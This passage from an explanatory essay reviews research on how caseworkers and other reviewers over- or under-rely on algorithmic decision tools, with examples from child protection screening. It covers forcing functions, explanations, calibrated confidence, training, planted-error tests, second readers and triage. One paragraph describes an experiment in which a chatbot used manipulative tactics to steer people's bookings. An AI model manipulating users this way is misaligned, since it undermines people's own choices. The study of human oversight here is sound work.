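| Buçinca and colleagues: forcing | 27% | 67% | 21% |

The 72% and 67% are approximate because they are derived from the overall averages, and the difference between them could be due to chance. If they are about right, forcing would have lowered accuracy with a tool that was wrong only 10% of the time. Even with forcing, people given wrong advice did far worse than people with no AI, who got 49% of the same questions right.

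Later results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists forcing among the methods with positive effects. *AI Watchdog* (2026) is less encouraging. In its experiment, a chatbot used manipulative tactics to steer people's choices, such as which hotel to book. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut the share of recommendations people followed from 72% to 54%. Also requiring people to write a response to the warning had no detectable additional benefit. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is a reason to doubt that another compulsory text box will make caseworkers think.

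People also dislike being slowed down. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy demanding mental work gain the most from forcing, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. But someone can enjoy hard problems and still doubt her answers, so it is unclear whether forcing helps unsure workers more than others.

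### Explaining the output, or only describing the case

An explanation helps most when checking it is easier than solving the problem. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced over-reliance the most. Partial explanations, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, were still better than none. In tasks like these, people can check the answer by following the explanation.

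A screener can't check a two-year forecast like that. A list of factors might show her that a jail record is missing, but not whether the model gives jail records too much weight. She may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent, which Ma and colleagues cite as a reason explanations can make people accept more wrong advice.

Allegheny's workers most wanted to edit the facts behind a score and recalculate it, but letting them do so carries a similar risk. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a study by Solomon in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow it, whether or not it was accurate. A screener who has removed an absent father from the calculation may trust the new score too much.

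Another option is to have the tool describe a case without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this online with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the system only attached a descriptive flag.

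This is some of the best evidence from professionals, although the emergencies were hypothetical. But people who can set aside flags can set aside good ones as well as bad ones, as teams in Douglas County did with many scores. Allegheny has instead made scores harder to set aside by preselecting decisions.

### Showing how sure the tool is

Confidence scores can help a caseworker decide which recommendations to doubt if they are well calibrated, meaning that a tool showing 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and AI advice with confidence scores. Accuracy rose by about 20% when the scores were well calibrated but by only 2% when they were not. With miscalibrated scores, people accepted wrong answers that came with high confidence and rejected right answers that came with low confidence.

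In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that people rarely notice when an AI system's stated confidence does not match its accuracy. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from a system that was right 70% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. The advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the displayed confidence matched the system's accuracy, 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. Only 26% of those with the overconfident system realised it was overconfident.

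In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on practice tasks. This time, 74% recognised the overconfidence, and participants adopted wrong advice less often. But they also trusted the system's answers less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones, so there was no significant net gain.

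Calibration alone is also not enough. A tool that is right 80% of the time and displays 80% on every case is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a worker decide which cases to check. In child protection, developers can compare predicted placements with actual ones, but they have no comparable record of which children were in danger on the day of the call. Workers also have to use the information, and Douglas County's teams did not discuss the placement rates on their screen.

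Neither experiment targeted people with low confidence. A display that shows when the tool's answer is uncertain might help them, but a wrong answer presented as certain could do them the most harm.

### Changing the worker's confidence in herself

Ma and colleagues tried to make people's confidence match their accuracy. They first compared three methods on 241 online volunteers who predicted people's incomes without AI. Some volunteers thought of reasons why their answer might be wrong, some bet coins on their answer, and some got feedback on 20 practice predictions. Thinking of reasons and getting feedback both improved calibration. Thinking of reasons was more demanding, and it seems a poor fit for caseworkers who already doubt themselves too much.

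The researchers then tested the feedback method with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. The 57 people who received feedback ended up more accurate than the 60 who did not. They rejected correct advice less often but followed wrong advice about as often as the others, so this remedy for self-doubt reduced under-reliance, not over-reliance. The improvement may not have come from a change in confidence, because the feedback group had also practised on 20 more cases with known answers and was already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice.

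Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, propose raising or lowering a person's confidence to suit the case. They asked 121 online workers to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 42% of the time if they had been unsure and 23% if they had been confident. The researchers say that shaping confidence could improve performance by nearly 50%, but they did not change anyone's confidence. The figure is the relative difference in how often confident and unsure people accepted advice, and it assumes that people whose confidence was changed would act like those who already felt that way.

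Their data also show why a general boost to confidence could backfire.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Unsure | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 43% | 21% |
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 41% | 28% |

If unsure people started to act like confident ones, their acceptance of wrong advice would fall by 22 percentage points and their acceptance of right advice by 13. That would help only if the AI were wrong in more than about 37% of disagreements. An agency would therefore need to know when a worker's doubt was misplaced. Simple models could predict with 67% accuracy whether someone felt confident, but not necessarily whether they should. The researchers suggest changing the tone of a text to influence how sure its reader feels, but doing this to a child's case file would amount to tampering with evidence.

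### Training and unaided practice

Training often shows a tool at its best. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. The radiologists then followed many of the wrong suggestions among the next 40. An agency could instead show new caseworkers some of the tool's mistakes before they use it. But in Li and colleagues' second experiment, people who learned about a system's faults stopped trusting its good advice too. A trainer should probably show where the tool tends to fail, such as with families who have just moved to the county, and include plenty of cases where the tool was right and the worker's instinct was wrong.

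Teaching people about automation bias has had mixed results. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which people did better after instructors explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. But the research that Green cites found that the bias persisted after training. Training against other cognitive errors, without AI involved, has also had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, such training reduced mental health professionals' errors on written cases in one randomised trial, but another trial found no such benefit for medical students.

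Practice without the tool should help workers who have never learned to decide alone. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* suggests that people who have worked with a biased aid may keep making its errors after they stop using it, which is another reason for such practice. But no trial has shown that unaided practice makes caseworkers better at resisting wrong scores.

The harm from hiding scores is easier to estimate. Suppose screeners are right 90% of the time with a tool and 80% without it. Hiding the score on one report in ten would lower overall accuracy by 1 percentage point, or ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 reports. Those errors could seriously harm families, so it would be better for screeners to practise without the tool on closed cases, or for a supervisor to see the score and check the decision. Screeners could also get feedback on closed cases, and one who finds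 that she is usually right without the tool has good reason to doubt herself less.

### Planted errors

Airports have a more developed way of checking whether reviewers are paying attention. Software inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage and tells the screener immediately when she spots one. If her monthly performance falls below a standard, she has to take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The system makes targets less rare, which matters because people miss more of them when they are rare. It also provides feedback that the job otherwise lacks, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* finds that planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it.

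*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses a similar test for AI oversight. An assessor would watch whether a reviewer detects wrong outputs and overrides them correctly, instead of checking that she has been trained and has a stop button. Asking reviewers how well they do can't replace this test. In a study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a fault.

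A child protection agency could test its screeners by putting wrong scores on closed files, which would endanger nobody. If 23 screeners each reviewed ten such files, the margin of error for d would be about 6 or 7 percentage points for the group. For a single screener it would be about 30, which is too wide to justify disciplining anyone. At 30 to 60 minutes a file, the reviews would take 115 to 230 hours. Adding an equal number of files with correct scores would double that time, but without them screeners could pass by overriding every score. Green would want the agency to run this test before adopting the tool.

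The test covers only mistakes that someone thought to plant. A screener may learn to catch missing jail records and still accept a score from a model that is inaccurate for large families. But the test would give her and her agency evidence about whether her self-doubt is justified, which almost nothing else in the job provides.

### Second readers

Adding a second reader may not reduce over-reliance. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Two people who see the same output first may make the same mistake.

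Even two independent reviewers can make decisions worse, depending on who can override the tool. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, and each reviewer corrects 30% of its errors and wrongly changes 5% of its right answers.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 30% | 5% | 88.5% |
| Two readers, either can override | 51% | 9.75% | 86.3% |
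| Two readers, both must agree to override | 9% | 0.25% | 90.7% |

Letting either of two readers override the algorithm corrects the most errors but gives the worst accuracy. Requiring both to agree before overriding it gives the best accuracy, mainly because they seldom change anything. This requirement could also discourage an unsure worker from speaking up when she has noticed something her colleague missed.

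Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles so that a person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee settles disagreements. The final reviewers would see only disputed cases, but the first person would still have to do the full work on every case.

### Saving human time for the cases where it helps

All these remedies are meant to improve every review. An agency could instead have people review fewer cases and give them more time for each. Reviewing a group of cases changes accuracy in that group by e·d − (1 − e)·f, which can be positive for hard cases and negative for easy ones.

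Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. It marks 100 cases as uncertain, and 40 of its errors are among them. The other 60 are among the remaining 900 cases. Reviewers correct half of the tool's errors but wrongly change 10% of its right answers. In the uncertain group they correct 20 cases and wrongly change 6, a net gain of 14. In the rest they correct 30 and wrongly change 84, a net loss of 54. Reviewing every case would therefore give 860 correct decisions, reviewing none would give 900, and reviewing only the uncertain cases would give 914.

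*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested a milder version, in which people saw every case but had more time when the AI's confidence was low. The extra time, combined with an explanation, improved results on cases where the AI was unsure and wrong. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a system that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, and requires independent thought only when the estimate favors the person. This could suit people who underrate themselves, by pushing them to think for themselves where they are strong. But Ma and colleagues report that some users doubted the system's estimate of their ability, which made it less effective.

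An agency saves more time when the tool is better at flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's cases and 30% of the other's.

British law would make it difficult to delegate easy cases entirely to an algorithm, since a case that nobody reviewed would count as solely automated. Workers who saw only hard cases would also lose practice on ordinary ones.

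A more basic difficulty is that a tool can't detect when a person has information it lacks. During Allegheny's database fault, a system that sent only uncertain cases to people might have closed reports whose scores were wrongly low, with no human review.
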